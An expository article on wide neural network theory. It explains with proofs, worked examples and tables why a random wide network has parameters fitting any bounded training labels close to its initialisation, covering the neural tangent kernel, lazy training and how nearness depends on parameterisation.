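# Why wide random neural networks can fit any target near their initialisation

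## What the claim says: "any target", "wide" and "near"

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for "this is a cat". Training adjusts the constants until the outputs agree with known examples. The constants usually start at random values, so the network begins as a random function with no connection to its task. Around 2018, theorists found that for very wide networks, constants that reproduce the training examples lie very close to almost every random starting point, even though the starting function is unrelated to the task.

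The simplest network to which this applies has one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates, its output is

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to m.

Each term of the sum is a neuron. Neuron i multiplies the input coordinates by its own weights wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant bᵢ called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weights vᵢ combine the neurons into one number. The number of neurons, m, is the width. Every neuron has d incoming weights, a bias and an output weight, so the network has p = m(d + 2) parameters. For example, a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so a network of width 1,000 that reads it has 786,000 parameters. If training adjusts only the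 output weights and leaves the rest at their random values, p is m.

The training data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. The squared loss, Σₛ (f(xₛ) − yₛ)², is zero exactly when the network fits the labels, meaning f(xₛ) = yₛ for every s. Fitting the labels therefore means solving n equations in p unknowns, the network's parameters. An overparameterised network has more unknowns than equations, so there are normally infinitely many solutions. The usual way to look for one is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

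The random starting values, called the initialisation, usually come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The output is a sum of m terms with random signs, so if the output weights had variance 1, its typical size would grow like √m as the network got wider. With variance 1/m, a typical output weight has size 1/√m and the output stays the same size at every width.

### The theorem and its origin

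Amari (2020) states the claim most plainly, as a theorem proved by elementary geometry in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*. For a random network with m neurons in each layer and n training examples, the parameters that minimise the squared loss lie, with high probability, in a neighbourhood of the starting parameters whose size goes to zero as m goes to infinity.

Some of the wording is looser than the mathematics. "With high probability" means with a probability that tends to 1 as the width grows, so "any random network" should be read as "almost any random network". There are also infinitely many optimal solutions, so "the optimal solution" means the one nearest the initialisation.

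The number of examples n stays fixed while the width m grows, and Amari notes that the argument fails once n exceeds roughly √m. A thousand examples would therefore need a width of about a million, so "wide" means wide relative to the amount of data. The labels must also stay below some fixed bound, because the correction to the weights grows in proportion to the error it has to remove. Within that bound, every possible set of labels has its own solution near the same random initialisation. The theorem doesn't cover whether training finds these solutions.

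Amari credits the discovery to Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The credit is fair for the idea, though none of their theorems states it this way. Their main results are about the tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the output at another. They showed that in the limit of infinite width this kernel takes a fixed value and keeps it throughout training. Their proof also shows that the weights leaving each hidden neuron change by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. They showed too that training reaches zero loss when the kernel is positive definite, which together with the bound on the weights amounts to the claim. A year later Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, gave an explicit bound on the distance that all the parameters move.

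### What counts as a target

Taken literally, Amari's title is about functions, and a network can fit a list of labels without fitting the function that produced them. Suppose the input is a single number, the true function is y = sin(πx), and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every label is then 0. Theorists often arrange for neurons to cancel in pairs at initialisation, so that the network outputs zero everywhere. Such a network fits these labels before any training, but it is wrong at every input between the integers. Training on these labels will not help, because the loss is already zero.

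The theorem covers fitting the n labels. The loss depends on the network only through its n outputs at the training points, so the "target" is a list of n numbers. Amari refers to "empirical finite samples" in his conclusion, and Jacot and colleagues also assume a finite dataset and treat functions that agree on it as equivalent.

Matching a continuous function at every point, unlike matching n labels, sets infinitely many conditions. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) point out that small changes to p parameters can move the network's function in at most p independent directions. Such changes can therefore reach every target near the starting function only if the space of targets has finitely many dimensions, which is true of lists of n labels but not of functions on an interval. For infinite-dimensional targets, they show that training which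 stays near the start converges to a local minimum that is in general not the best one, and that better parameters may exist further away. The reasonable goal is then to match the function up to some small error. Amari remarks that this should be possible for sufficiently smooth functions with equally small changes to the weights, but leaves it to a separate proof.

The theorem holds for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips, so the existence of a nearby fit is no evidence that the network has found the rule that generated the data. What happens between the training points depends on which of the many fits the network ends up with. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) works this out for wide ReLU networks. With one input coordinate and suitable uniform random weights, and after a straight-line trend is subtracted from the labels,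 gradient descent adds a natural cubic spline to the starting function, up to an error of order 1/√m. This spline is a smooth curve that passes through the required corrections with as little bending as possible. The result is a good guess if the true rule is smooth on the scale of the gaps between the data, but for the sine wave above it is a flat line.

### How near is near

"Near" can refer to the change in a single weight, the change in all the weights of one neuron, or the total (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. These distances behave differently as the width grows, and they also depend on the network's parameterisation.

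A network of width m can shift its output by 1 by changing only its output weights, which start with variance 1/m. If each of the m output weights moves by about 1/m in the helpful direction, the contributions add up to about 1. The squared changes sum to m × 1/m² = 1/m, so the vector of output weights moves a total distance of about 1/√m. Its initial length is about 1, because its m squared entries average about 1/m. In a network of width 10,000, ignoring constants that depend on the data, a typical output weight has initial size 0.01 and moves by 0.0001, while the whole vector has length 1 and moves by 0.01.

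Jacot and colleagues use another convention, in which the weights have variance 1 at every width and a factor of 1/√m in the formula keeps the output under control. They point out that the network can still represent the same set of functions. For the output weights, only the units change, so each weight and each change to it is √m times larger. At width 10,000, a weight starts at about 1 and moves by 0.01, while the vector of output weights starts with length 100 and moves by 1. The vector still moves by 1 however wide the network becomes. The main theorem of Lee and colleagues uses this convention, so they divide the total distance by √m before stating that it vanishes. Their separate theorem for the variance-1/m convention bounds the summed length of all gradient descent steps by a constant divided by √m.

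Amari adds that the result also holds in the unit-variance convention. This is true for the change in each weight and for the total change relative to the length of the initial weight vector, but not for the total distance moved, which is the natural reading of the theorem's shrinking neighbourhood.

| How the output is written | Typical starting weight | Change per weight | Length of starting vector | Total move | Move relative to start |
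|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain sum, variance 1/m | 1/√m | 1/m | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| sum times 1/√m, variance 1 | 1 | 1/√m | √m | 1 | 1/√m |
| sum times 1/m, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | √m | √m | 1 |

*Output weights only; orders of magnitude as the width m grows, with the data fixed.*

Nearness depends on the scale of the output at least as much as on the number of neurons. In the last row, where the factor is 1/m, each neuron has so little influence that all of them must move by an amount that does not shrink as m grows, so the nearest solution is not near in any of these senses. Chizat and colleagues treat 1/m as the critical case. When the factor shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m does, the weights of very wide networks hardly move. At exactly 1/m, the networks approach a different limit, the mean-field limit, in which they do not reduce to their linear approximation. They also show that a network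 need not be wide for its parameters to stay near their initial values. If a model of fixed size has enough parameters to fit the labels, and its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the parameters need to move only by about 1/α.

Counting by neuron includes the hidden weights, and the variance-1/m and unit-variance conventions then differ by more than a change of units. In Jin and Montúfar's comparison for the variance-1/m convention, the output's response to an output weight is of order 1, while its response to a hidden weight is of order 1/√m, because the small output weight multiplies it. All the hidden weights together therefore move only about 1/m, against 1/√m for the output weights, and training the full network gives nearly the same function as training the output weights alone. In the unit-variance convention both responses are of order 1/√m, so both layers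 contribute comparably to the change in the output, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights shift by about 1/√m. The closest solution in one convention is therefore generally not the closest in the other.

Lee and colleagues checked the relative measure by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers, at a range of widths, on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change fell like 1/√m in the first and last weight matrices and like 1/m in the matrices between hidden layers. The rates differ because a matrix between two hidden layers has m² entries, so in the unit-variance convention its starting length is m, whereas the first and last matrices start at a length proportional to √m. This was an easy test because 128 images is a very small training set. In the same work, the gap between networks and their linear approximations widened as the number of examples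 grew.

### The universal approximation theorem

Readers who have seen the statement that "a neural network can represent any function" have probably met a different result, the universal approximation theorem. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recount that which functions a model can represent was among the earliest theoretical questions in machine learning. They class the infinitely wide network as a simplifying limit, like those that physicists use. Several mathematicians, among them George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik, proved the universal approximation theorem in the late 1980s. It states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, there is a one-hidden-layer network, with some width and some weights, that stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the region. Later work established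 that this holds exactly when the activation function is not a polynomial.

Both results need that condition, for much the same reason. If φ squares its input and x is a single number, a network of any width is a quadratic ax² + bx + c. A quadratic has only three free constants, so it can't follow an arbitrary curve or, in general, fit four labels. This is why Jacot and colleagues assume a non-polynomial activation when they prove that their kernel is positive definite for inputs on a sphere.

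The two theorems have little else in common, and neither implies the other. In universal approximation, we can choose the width and every weight to fit a given target. In Amari's theorem, the weights are drawn at random first and the solution has to be close to them, but it has to be right at only n points. For the sine wave, universal approximation guarantees a network that follows the curve from 0 to 3 as closely as one likes, but gives no information about how far that network's weights are from a random draw.

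## Why a nearby solution exists: many random features, few constraints

The simplest proof leaves the hidden weights at their random values and trains only the m output weights. Each hidden neuron computes a fixed random function of the input, called a random feature, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these features. Because the weights inside the nonlinear function φ are fixed, the output is linear in the trained weights. Amari begins with this case. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) uses it as a baseline for harder theorems about training the hidden weights.

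### The shortest correction

Let X be the matrix of feature values, with one row for each of the n training points and one column for each of the m neurons, so that Xₛᵢ = φ(wᵢ · xₛ + bᵢ). The network's n outputs are then Xv, where v is the vector of output weights. X is also the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the trained parameters, because the derivative of the output with respect to vᵢ is the value of feature i. If training starts at v₀, the error vector e = y − Xv₀ lists how far each output is from its label. A change Δv fits the labels when

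XΔv = e.

When m is much larger than n, many different changes to v₀ give a fit. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) describes the common choice among the fits of a linear model, the one with the smallest norm (length). Here the relevant length is that of the move away from v₀.

To find the shortest move, split any Δv into a combination of the rows of X and a remainder at right angles to every row. Each entry of XΔv is the inner product of Δv with one row, so the remainder has no effect on the outputs. By Pythagoras it still adds to the length. The shortest move therefore has no remainder, and it can be written as Xᵀa, where a is a list of n coefficients, one per training point. Substituting this into the equation gives XXᵀa = e, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹e and

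Δv = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e.

This is the minimum-norm correction, and its squared length is eᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e. Every other fit is this correction plus a vector u with Xu = 0.

### Why it shrinks as the network widens

For a network that trains only its output weights, XXᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for training points s and t is the sum, over all m neurons, of the neuron's response to xₛ times its response to xₜ. The neurons are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers the sum is close to m times the average product. Write G for the n by n matrix of these averages. Then XXᵀ ≈ mG, its inverse is about G⁻¹/m, and the length of the correction is about

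√(eᵀG⁻¹e) / √m.

Neither G nor the typical size of e depends on the width m, so the distance to the nearest fit falls like 1/√m. The coefficients in a are of order 1/m. The change in each weight is a sum of n of these coefficients, each multiplied by a feature value of order 1, so it is also of order 1/m.

Amari's derivation puts a solution in a 1/√m-neighbourhood of the starting weights, but his geometric summary a few pages later puts it in a 1/m-neighbourhood. The 1/√m rate is right for the change in the whole weight vector, while 1/m is the rate for a single weight.

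The matrix G also determines which errors need the longest corrections. An eigenvector of G is a pattern of errors that G only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an error e is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the correction has length ‖e‖/√(mλ). Among eigenvectors of equal length, the one with the smallest eigenvalue therefore needs the longest correction.

### Two inputs, worked through

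Take ReLU features without biases, hidden weights from a standard Gaussian, and two inputs of length 1 with an angle θ between them. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give a closed form from which the average product of a neuron's two responses follows:

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

The average, which is half their kernel, is 0.5 when the inputs coincide and 0.159 when they are at right angles. For two inputs at right angles, XXᵀ is therefore about m times [[0.5, 0.159], [0.159, 0.5]].

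Suppose the starting output is 1 too low at x₁ and 1 too high at x₂, so that e = (1, −1). Multiplying the matrix of averages by (1, −1) gives 0.341 times (1, −1), so this error is an eigenvector and the correction is easy to write down:

Δvᵢ = [φ(wᵢ · x₁) − φ(wᵢ · x₂)] / 0.341m.

Each output weight moves in proportion to how much more strongly its neuron responds to x₁ than to x₂. The change in the output weight vector has length √(2/(0.341m)), or 2.42/√m, which is 0.24 at width 100 and 0.024 at width 10,000. The starting vector has length about 1 at both widths. In the wider network, if a neuron responds to x₁ with 1 and to x₂ with 0, its output weight changes by about 0.0003, compared with a typical starting size of 0.01. The distance varies between random networks by roughly 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000.

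When the inputs are 10 degrees apart, the average product rises to 0.4927 and the eigenvalue for (1, −1) drops to 0.0073. Correcting the same error then requires moving the weights a distance of about 1.65 at width 100 and 0.165 at width 10,000. At width 100, this is further than the starting weights are from zero. The distance is larger because almost every neuron responds nearly equally to the two inputs, so changing its output weight shifts both outputs by nearly the same amount, and only the small differences between the responses can separate them.

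| Angle between inputs | Error to remove | Eigenvalue of G | Move at m = 100 | Move at m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, −1) | 0.341 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 90° | (1, 1) | 0.659 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 10° | (1, −1) | 0.0073 | 1.65 | 0.165 |
| 10° | (1, 1) | 0.993 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1° | (1, −1) | 0.000076 | 16 | 1.6 |

*Computed from the average matrix G; the starting vector of output weights has length about 1.*

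Close inputs require a large weight change only when their outputs need opposite corrections. When both outputs are too low by the same amount, closeness helps, because raising one output raises the other with almost no further change to the weights. For small angles, Cho and Saul's expansion puts the eigenvalue for (1, −1) at about θ²/4. Halving the angle therefore doubles the distance the weights must move, and it takes four times the width to bring that distance back down.

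Random inputs in high dimensions are usually nearly at right angles to one another. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), a comparison of activation designs, uses this to simplify the same ReLU formula. When n inputs are all exactly at right angles, the smallest eigenvalue of G stays at 0.341 however large n is. But real datasets can contain nearly identical inputs, such as photographs taken a moment apart.

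### The same argument on a sphere

Amari's second theorem gives a geometric view of the result. The starting vector v₀ has length close to 1 and a uniformly random direction, so in a wide network it is effectively a random point on the unit sphere in m dimensions. The rows of X span only an n-dimensional subspace, and only the part of v₀ in that subspace affects the outputs at the training points. The theorem states that the projection of the random point onto this subspace is asymptotically Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 1/m in each direction.

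The squares of the m coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/m, which is the variance. Amari explains the concentration by slicing the sphere. The share of the surface in a thin slice at height z along any axis is proportional to (1 − z²)^((m − 3)/2). On an ordinary globe, m is 3 and the exponent is zero, so slices of equal thickness have equal area at every latitude. With m = 10,000, the exponent is nearly 5,000. A slice at height 0.01 then has 61% of the area of a slice at the equator, and one at height 0.1 has about 10⁻²² of that area. Almost the whole surface lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever axis one picks.

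*An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (2025) calls this fact about spheres the classical Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel lemma. Diaconis and Freedman found an explicit error bound in 1987, which *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) improved by a factor of more than two. Replacing the true distribution of the projection by the Gaussian changes the probability of any event by at most (n + 3)/(m − n − 3), which is 0.0005 for two training points and a width of 10,000.

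For a given list of labels y, the weight vectors that fit form a flat set of m − n dimensions. Its closest point to the centre of the sphere is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, at a distance of order 1/√m. The projection of v₀ onto the n directions spanned by the rows of X is also within order 1/√m of the centre. The distance from v₀ to the flat set equals the distance between these two points, because the other m − n coordinates of v₀ can stay as they are. It is therefore at most of order 1/√m.

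Almost all of the length of v₀ lies in directions that the labels do not constrain, so the choice of v₀ hardly matters. A random step from v₀ would still almost never fit the labels, because n particular coordinates would have to be right.

Amari gives the radius of the small ball as 1/√m. This is the right order for fixed n, but the squares of the n coordinates add up, so the projection has length about √(n/m). With 100 training points and 10,000 neurons, that length is about 0.1.

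### What the free directions do elsewhere

With two training points and 10,000 neurons, the output weights can move in 9,998 independent directions without changing either training output. Each gradient with respect to these weights is a combination of the rows of the feature matrix X, so gradient descent doesn't change the part of the initial weights v₀ that lies along those directions. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) notes that, with small enough steps, gradient descent ends at the fit closest to the initialisation.

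That is usually not the fit with the smallest weights. Amari remarks that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, would lead to the smallest fit, and he expects that fit to generalise best. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) supports his expectation in a simplified linear regression model. It shows in a lemma that when a random vector in the free directions is added to the smallest fit, the expected error on new data grows with the square of the distance from that fit.

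The directions are free only at the training points. In the two-input example, the output at a third input at right angles to x₁ and x₂ varies between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.71 before training. After the network has fitted both labels exactly, the standard deviation is still 0.65, and greater width does not reduce it.

### The premises and the objections to them

For frozen features, the whole argument has five steps:

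1. With the hidden weights fixed, fitting the labels means solving XΔv = e exactly.
2. The number of training points n is fixed while m grows, so XXᵀ approaches mG.
3. The training inputs are distinct, so the smallest eigenvalue λ of G is positive.
4. The labels are bounded, so ‖e‖ is at most a constant times √n.
5. The nearest fit is therefore at most about ‖e‖/√(mλ) away, and this distance goes to zero.

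Amari infers that the inverse of XXᵀ shrinks like 1/m from the fact that the entries of XXᵀ grow like m, but this also requires the smallest eigenvalue of G to be positive. If φ were the identity and the network had no biases, every diagonal entry of XXᵀ would still grow like m, but G would have rank at most d and so no inverse when n > d. A nonlinear activation normally removes this obstacle if the inputs are distinct. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that if two identical inputs have different labels, no weights can fit both.

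Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, bound the smallest eigenvalue of G using the distance between inputs, rather than assuming only that the inputs are distinct. They take inputs of length 1 and ReLU neurons without biases, and let δ be the smallest distance from any input to another input or to that other input's mirror image through the origin. For the output weights, the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least of order δ⁴, apart from a factor that depends on d and the logarithm of 1/δ. A width of about n/λ, up to logarithms, is enough for XXᵀ/m to satisfy the same bound.

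Without a bias, a ReLU neuron's responses to the mirror-image inputs x and −x differ by exactly w · x, a linear function of x. If the inputs include more than d such pairs, where d is the input dimension, the responses are linearly dependent and the network cannot fit some labels. Adding biases removes this problem.

Their upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue generalises the two-input example. They take the closest pair of inputs and test the kernel on the error (1, −1). The distance between the closest pair depends strongly on the dimension. For n points spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the smallest gap is of order n^(−2/(d−1)). Ignoring constants, the smallest gap among 10,000 points is about 0.0001 on a sphere in three dimensions and close to 1 in 784 dimensions.

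The assumption that labels are bounded matters because the distance the weights must move depends on the labels' units. A network that predicts house prices in dollars has to move its weights about a thousand times as far as one that predicts them in thousands of dollars. Classification labels are usually 0 or 1, so they already satisfy the assumption.

Amari limits the theory to n below about √m, based on a remark that bounds the change in each weight by order n²/m. One can get this n² by assuming that the n² terms in Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e, each of order 1/m, all have the same sign.

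Amari's bound is far too pessimistic for frozen features. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that a width of about n log²n/λ keeps the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ at roughly mλ/2 or more. The distance to the nearest fit is then at most of order √(n/λm), and a typical weight changes by order √n/m when λ is constant. With 1,000 training points and 100,000 neurons, a typical output weight starts at about 0.003. Amari's bound would allow it to change by 10, while √n/m is 0.0003. A nearby fit therefore still exists well past n = √m, and problems arise only when n gets close to m.

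In the idealised case where the feature values are independent standard Gaussians, the mean squared length of the correction is exactly ‖e‖²/(m − n − 1), which grows as m falls towards n. For 1,000 training points, each with an error of size 1, this gives the following distances.

| Width m | Distance to the nearest fit |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
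| 1,100 | 3.2 |
| 1,010 | 10.5 |

*Root-mean-square distance for n = 1,000 and independent Gaussian features.*

Real features are correlated, which changes the constants, but the blow-up near m = n also occurs outside the Gaussian case. *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model* (2020) reports that the matrix of a random feature model is nearly singular when there are as many features as data points, and well behaved when there are many more features than points.

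Counting neurons can also overstate how many useful features a network has, since many neurons may compute nearly the same thing. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, therefore measure effective width, the number of independent directions needed to describe the features to a given accuracy. They test it on sparse parity, where each input is a list of D random signs and the label is the product of a few of them. When the features do not depend on the target and the effective width is far below the number of samples N, an exact fit needs output weights whose absolute values sum to at least order N√D. Such a fit, if one exists, is therefore very far from the initialisation.

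### From the output weights to every layer

Ordinary training changes all the weights, so Amari extends the proof by adding a column to the Jacobian for every hidden weight. The tangent kernel is then the sum of XXᵀ and a second matrix from the hidden weights. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so adding the second can shorten the minimum-norm correction but not lengthen it.

Amari states that the hidden-weight part also grows like m, but under his initialisation it stays at order 1, because the small output weights scale down the effect of every hidden weight. This error does not affect the argument, because XXᵀ grows like m on its own.

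A more serious gap is that the formula for the correction holds only for the linearised network, the first-order approximation around the starting weights. Once the hidden weights move, the actual network is no longer linear in the trained parameters. Amari states the formula with the condition "provided Δθ is small", where Δθ is the change in all the parameters, and then uses it to show that Δθ is small. A small solution of the linearised equation need not make the network itself fit the target. A full proof has to bound the terms that linearisation drops, such as the product of a hidden weight's change and an output weight's change, and show that a small further change in the parameters removes the remaining error.

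A nearby fit exists even without that proof, because the full network can leave its hidden weights unchanged. The frozen-feature solution is therefore also an exact solution for the full network, at a distance of order 1/√m. The same holds for a deep network if one freezes everything except the output weights, as long as the last hidden layer's features differ enough between training points. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) shows that deep ReLU networks meet this condition when the inputs are suitably random and the earlier layers are not too narrow. The smallest singular value of a hidden layer's feature matrix then stays safely above zero once that layer's width reaches about n, up to logarithms. Linearisation matters instead for working out where training ends up when all layers change at once.

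## When the linear picture holds for a whole network: the tangent kernel and lazy training

Once all the layers train together, the network's output is no longer linear in the trained weights, so the formulas for frozen features describe only its linearisation. The Jacobian J now has one row for each of the n training points and one column for each of the p parameters, and the tangent kernel is K = JJᵀ. If J and K stay nearly constant while the weights move, the network trains like a linear model and finishes very close to the fit nearest its initial weights.

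### The kernel of a fully trained network

In the unit-variance convention, a network with one hidden layer and no biases computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x).

Its derivative with respect to the output weight vᵢ is φ(wᵢ · x)/√m. Its derivative with respect to the hidden weights wᵢ is vᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x/√m, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. To get the kernel entry for two inputs x and x′, multiply the derivatives at x by those at x′ and add over all the weights. The result has two parts, which Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives for an audience of physicists:

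K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · x′) + (x · x′) (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(wᵢ · x) φ′(wᵢ · x′).

The first sum comes from the output weights. In a wide network it approaches G, the matrix of average feature products from the frozen-feature argument. The second sum comes from the hidden weights. Both are averages over m independent neurons, so in a wide network each is almost the same for every random draw.

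For ReLU, the slope is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is not. The second sum is then about x · x′ times the probability that a random neuron is active at both inputs, which is (π − θ)/2π for inputs at an angle θ. This formula extends the earlier two-input example to the full network. The table gives the eigenvalue for the error (1, −1), where one output is too low and the other too high, and the length of the move that corrects it.

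| Angle between inputs | Output-weight part | Hidden-weight part | Total eigenvalue | Move, output weights only | Move, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.341 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 2.42 | 1.54 |
| 10° | 0.0073 | 0.0350 | 0.0423 | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| 1° | 0.000076 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 162 | 26 |

*Infinite-width averages for ReLU without biases and inputs of length 1. In the unit-variance convention the moves do not depend on m, while the starting weight vector grows like √m.*

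The hidden weights help most when the inputs are close together. A fraction θ/π of the neurons are active at only one of the two inputs, and changing the hidden weights of such a neuron shifts one output without changing the other. For small angles, the hidden-weight part of the eigenvalue is therefore about θ/(2π), much larger than the θ²/4 from the output weights.

For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the infinite-width kernel one layer at a time. Adding a layer multiplies the kernel of the layers below by the average product of the new neurons' slopes at the two inputs, then adds the average product of their responses. The multiplied term accounts for all the weights below the new neurons, and the added term for the weights that read them out.

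### How the errors shrink

Suppose training minimises half the squared loss with steps so small that time is effectively continuous. Write e = y − f for the error vector, which now changes during training. Gradient descent then moves the parameters at the rate Jᵀe. The outputs change at J times that rate, which is JJᵀe = Ke. The labels do not change, so

de/dt = −Ke.

This equation is exact for any network at any moment, with K evaluated at the current weights. It becomes easy to solve when K is constant:

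e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0).

If the starting error is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, it keeps its pattern and shrinks by the factor exp(−λt). Any other error is a sum of eigenvectors, each of which decays at its own rate. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, the error (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.96 and halves in 0.35 units of time, while the error (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.0423 and takes 16.4 units to halve.

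At time t the weights have moved by JᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt))e(0), which tends to the minimum-norm correction as t grows. The linearised network therefore ends training at the fit whose weights are closest to their initial values. The same algebra gives its output at any new input. As Lee and colleagues point out, this means one can compute the whole course of training from the starting outputs and the starting kernel, without running gradient descent.

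Real training takes steps of finite size η, and each step multiplies the error pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ instead. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, because its error pattern grows if η exceeds 2/λ. The smallest eigenvalue then determines how many steps the slowest pattern takes to shrink.

Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted decay on 512 images of handwritten digits. The three largest eigenvalues of the kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the corresponding errors should halve in about 15, 640 and 890 units of time. The first eigenvector was almost a constant function, so the network corrects an error shared by all the images long before it corrects errors that differ between them. They then chose a target that differed from the starting function only along the second eigenvector, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A perfectly linear network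 would move to this target in a straight line, and the wider networks deviated less from that line. The narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grew during training.

An error disappears completely only if it has no component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue zero. Every error disappears if K is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, which happens exactly when the n rows of J are linearly independent. Since neither part of K has negative eigenvalues, K is positive definite if either part is. In the infinite-width limit, K is positive definite if the inputs are distinct and have equal length, and the network has biases and a non-polynomial activation.

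The exceptions from the frozen-feature case remain when the hidden weights are trained too. Identical inputs still produce identical rows of J. In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x whatever the hidden weights are, so some labels cannot be fitted if the data contain more than d mirror-image pairs.

### Why the kernel hardly changes

In the unit-variance convention, a wide network can raise its output at one training point by 1 while each weight moves by only about 1/√m, because the contributions of the m neurons add up. Each neuron's input wᵢ · x starts at order 1 and shifts by about 1/√m, and the neuron's response shifts by a similar amount. The kernel is an average over neurons of products of responses, slopes and output weights, so if each product changes by at most about 1/√m, the kernel does too.

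Suppose the two inputs are again at right angles, the error is (1, −1) and the width is 10,000. If a neuron starts with output weight 1 and responds to x₁ with 1 and to x₂ with 0, training raises both its output weight and its response to x₁ to about 1.012. At width 100, both would rise to 1.12.

The 1/√m estimate of the kernel's change is too high because many changes cancel. To raise the output, neurons with positive output weights have to respond more strongly and those with negative output weights less strongly. About half the output weights are negative, so the average over neurons changes by only about 1/m. Lee and colleagues measured the kernel's change at a range of widths and found that it shrank at close to this faster rate as width increased.

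A more general argument uses second derivatives. The error of a first-order Taylor approximation is at most half the curvature times the square of the distance moved, where the curvature is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. This curvature measures how fast the Jacobian can change as the weights move.

| Quantity | One neuron | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
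| Length of the vector of first derivatives | 1/√m | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the second derivatives | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Distance the weights move | 1/√m | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1/m | 1 |
| Error of the linearisation, at most | 1/m^(3/2) | 1/√m |

*Orders of magnitude in the unit-variance convention, with one hidden layer and the data fixed.*

The argument works because first derivatives accumulate across neurons but second derivatives do not. Each of the m neurons contributes about 1/m to the squared length of the vector of first derivatives, so that length is about 1. The output is a sum over neurons, so every second derivative that mixes the weights of two different neurons is zero. The matrix of second derivatives therefore splits into m separate blocks, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest eigenvalue of any single block, which is of order 1/√m. A move of length 1 then changes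 the Jacobian by at most about 1/√m, while the Jacobian stays of order 1.

In a deep network the blocks are no longer separate, because each hidden neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2020 result by Liu and colleagues that gives nearly the same bound. At large enough width, within any fixed distance of the initialisation, the Jacobian stays below a constant and the second derivatives stay below a constant times (log m)^c/√m, where c depends on the architecture. The result requires a smooth activation and a linear output layer. This excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero. However, a ReLU neuron switches on or off during training only if its input started within about 1/√m of zero, and only about one neuron in √m starts that close.

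These bounds assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance of the start. They do if the errors decay quickly, which happens if the kernel is stable, but that is what the bounds are supposed to prove. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard way to avoid this circularity. Suppose that, up to some time, all the eigenvalues of K lie between λ and a larger number Λ. The error then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt). The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, which is at most √Λ‖e‖. Integrating this bound over time shows that they travel at most √Λ‖e(0)‖/λ, a distance that does not depend on m. In a wide enough network, the kernel changes so little over that distance that its eigenvalues stay well inside the limits. The assumption therefore holds a little longer, and by the same reasoning it never fails.

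This argument gives a loose bound. For the two inputs at 10 degrees, it allows a path of length 47, although the linearised network moves only 6.9. Proofs of this type therefore require more width than the linear picture suggests.

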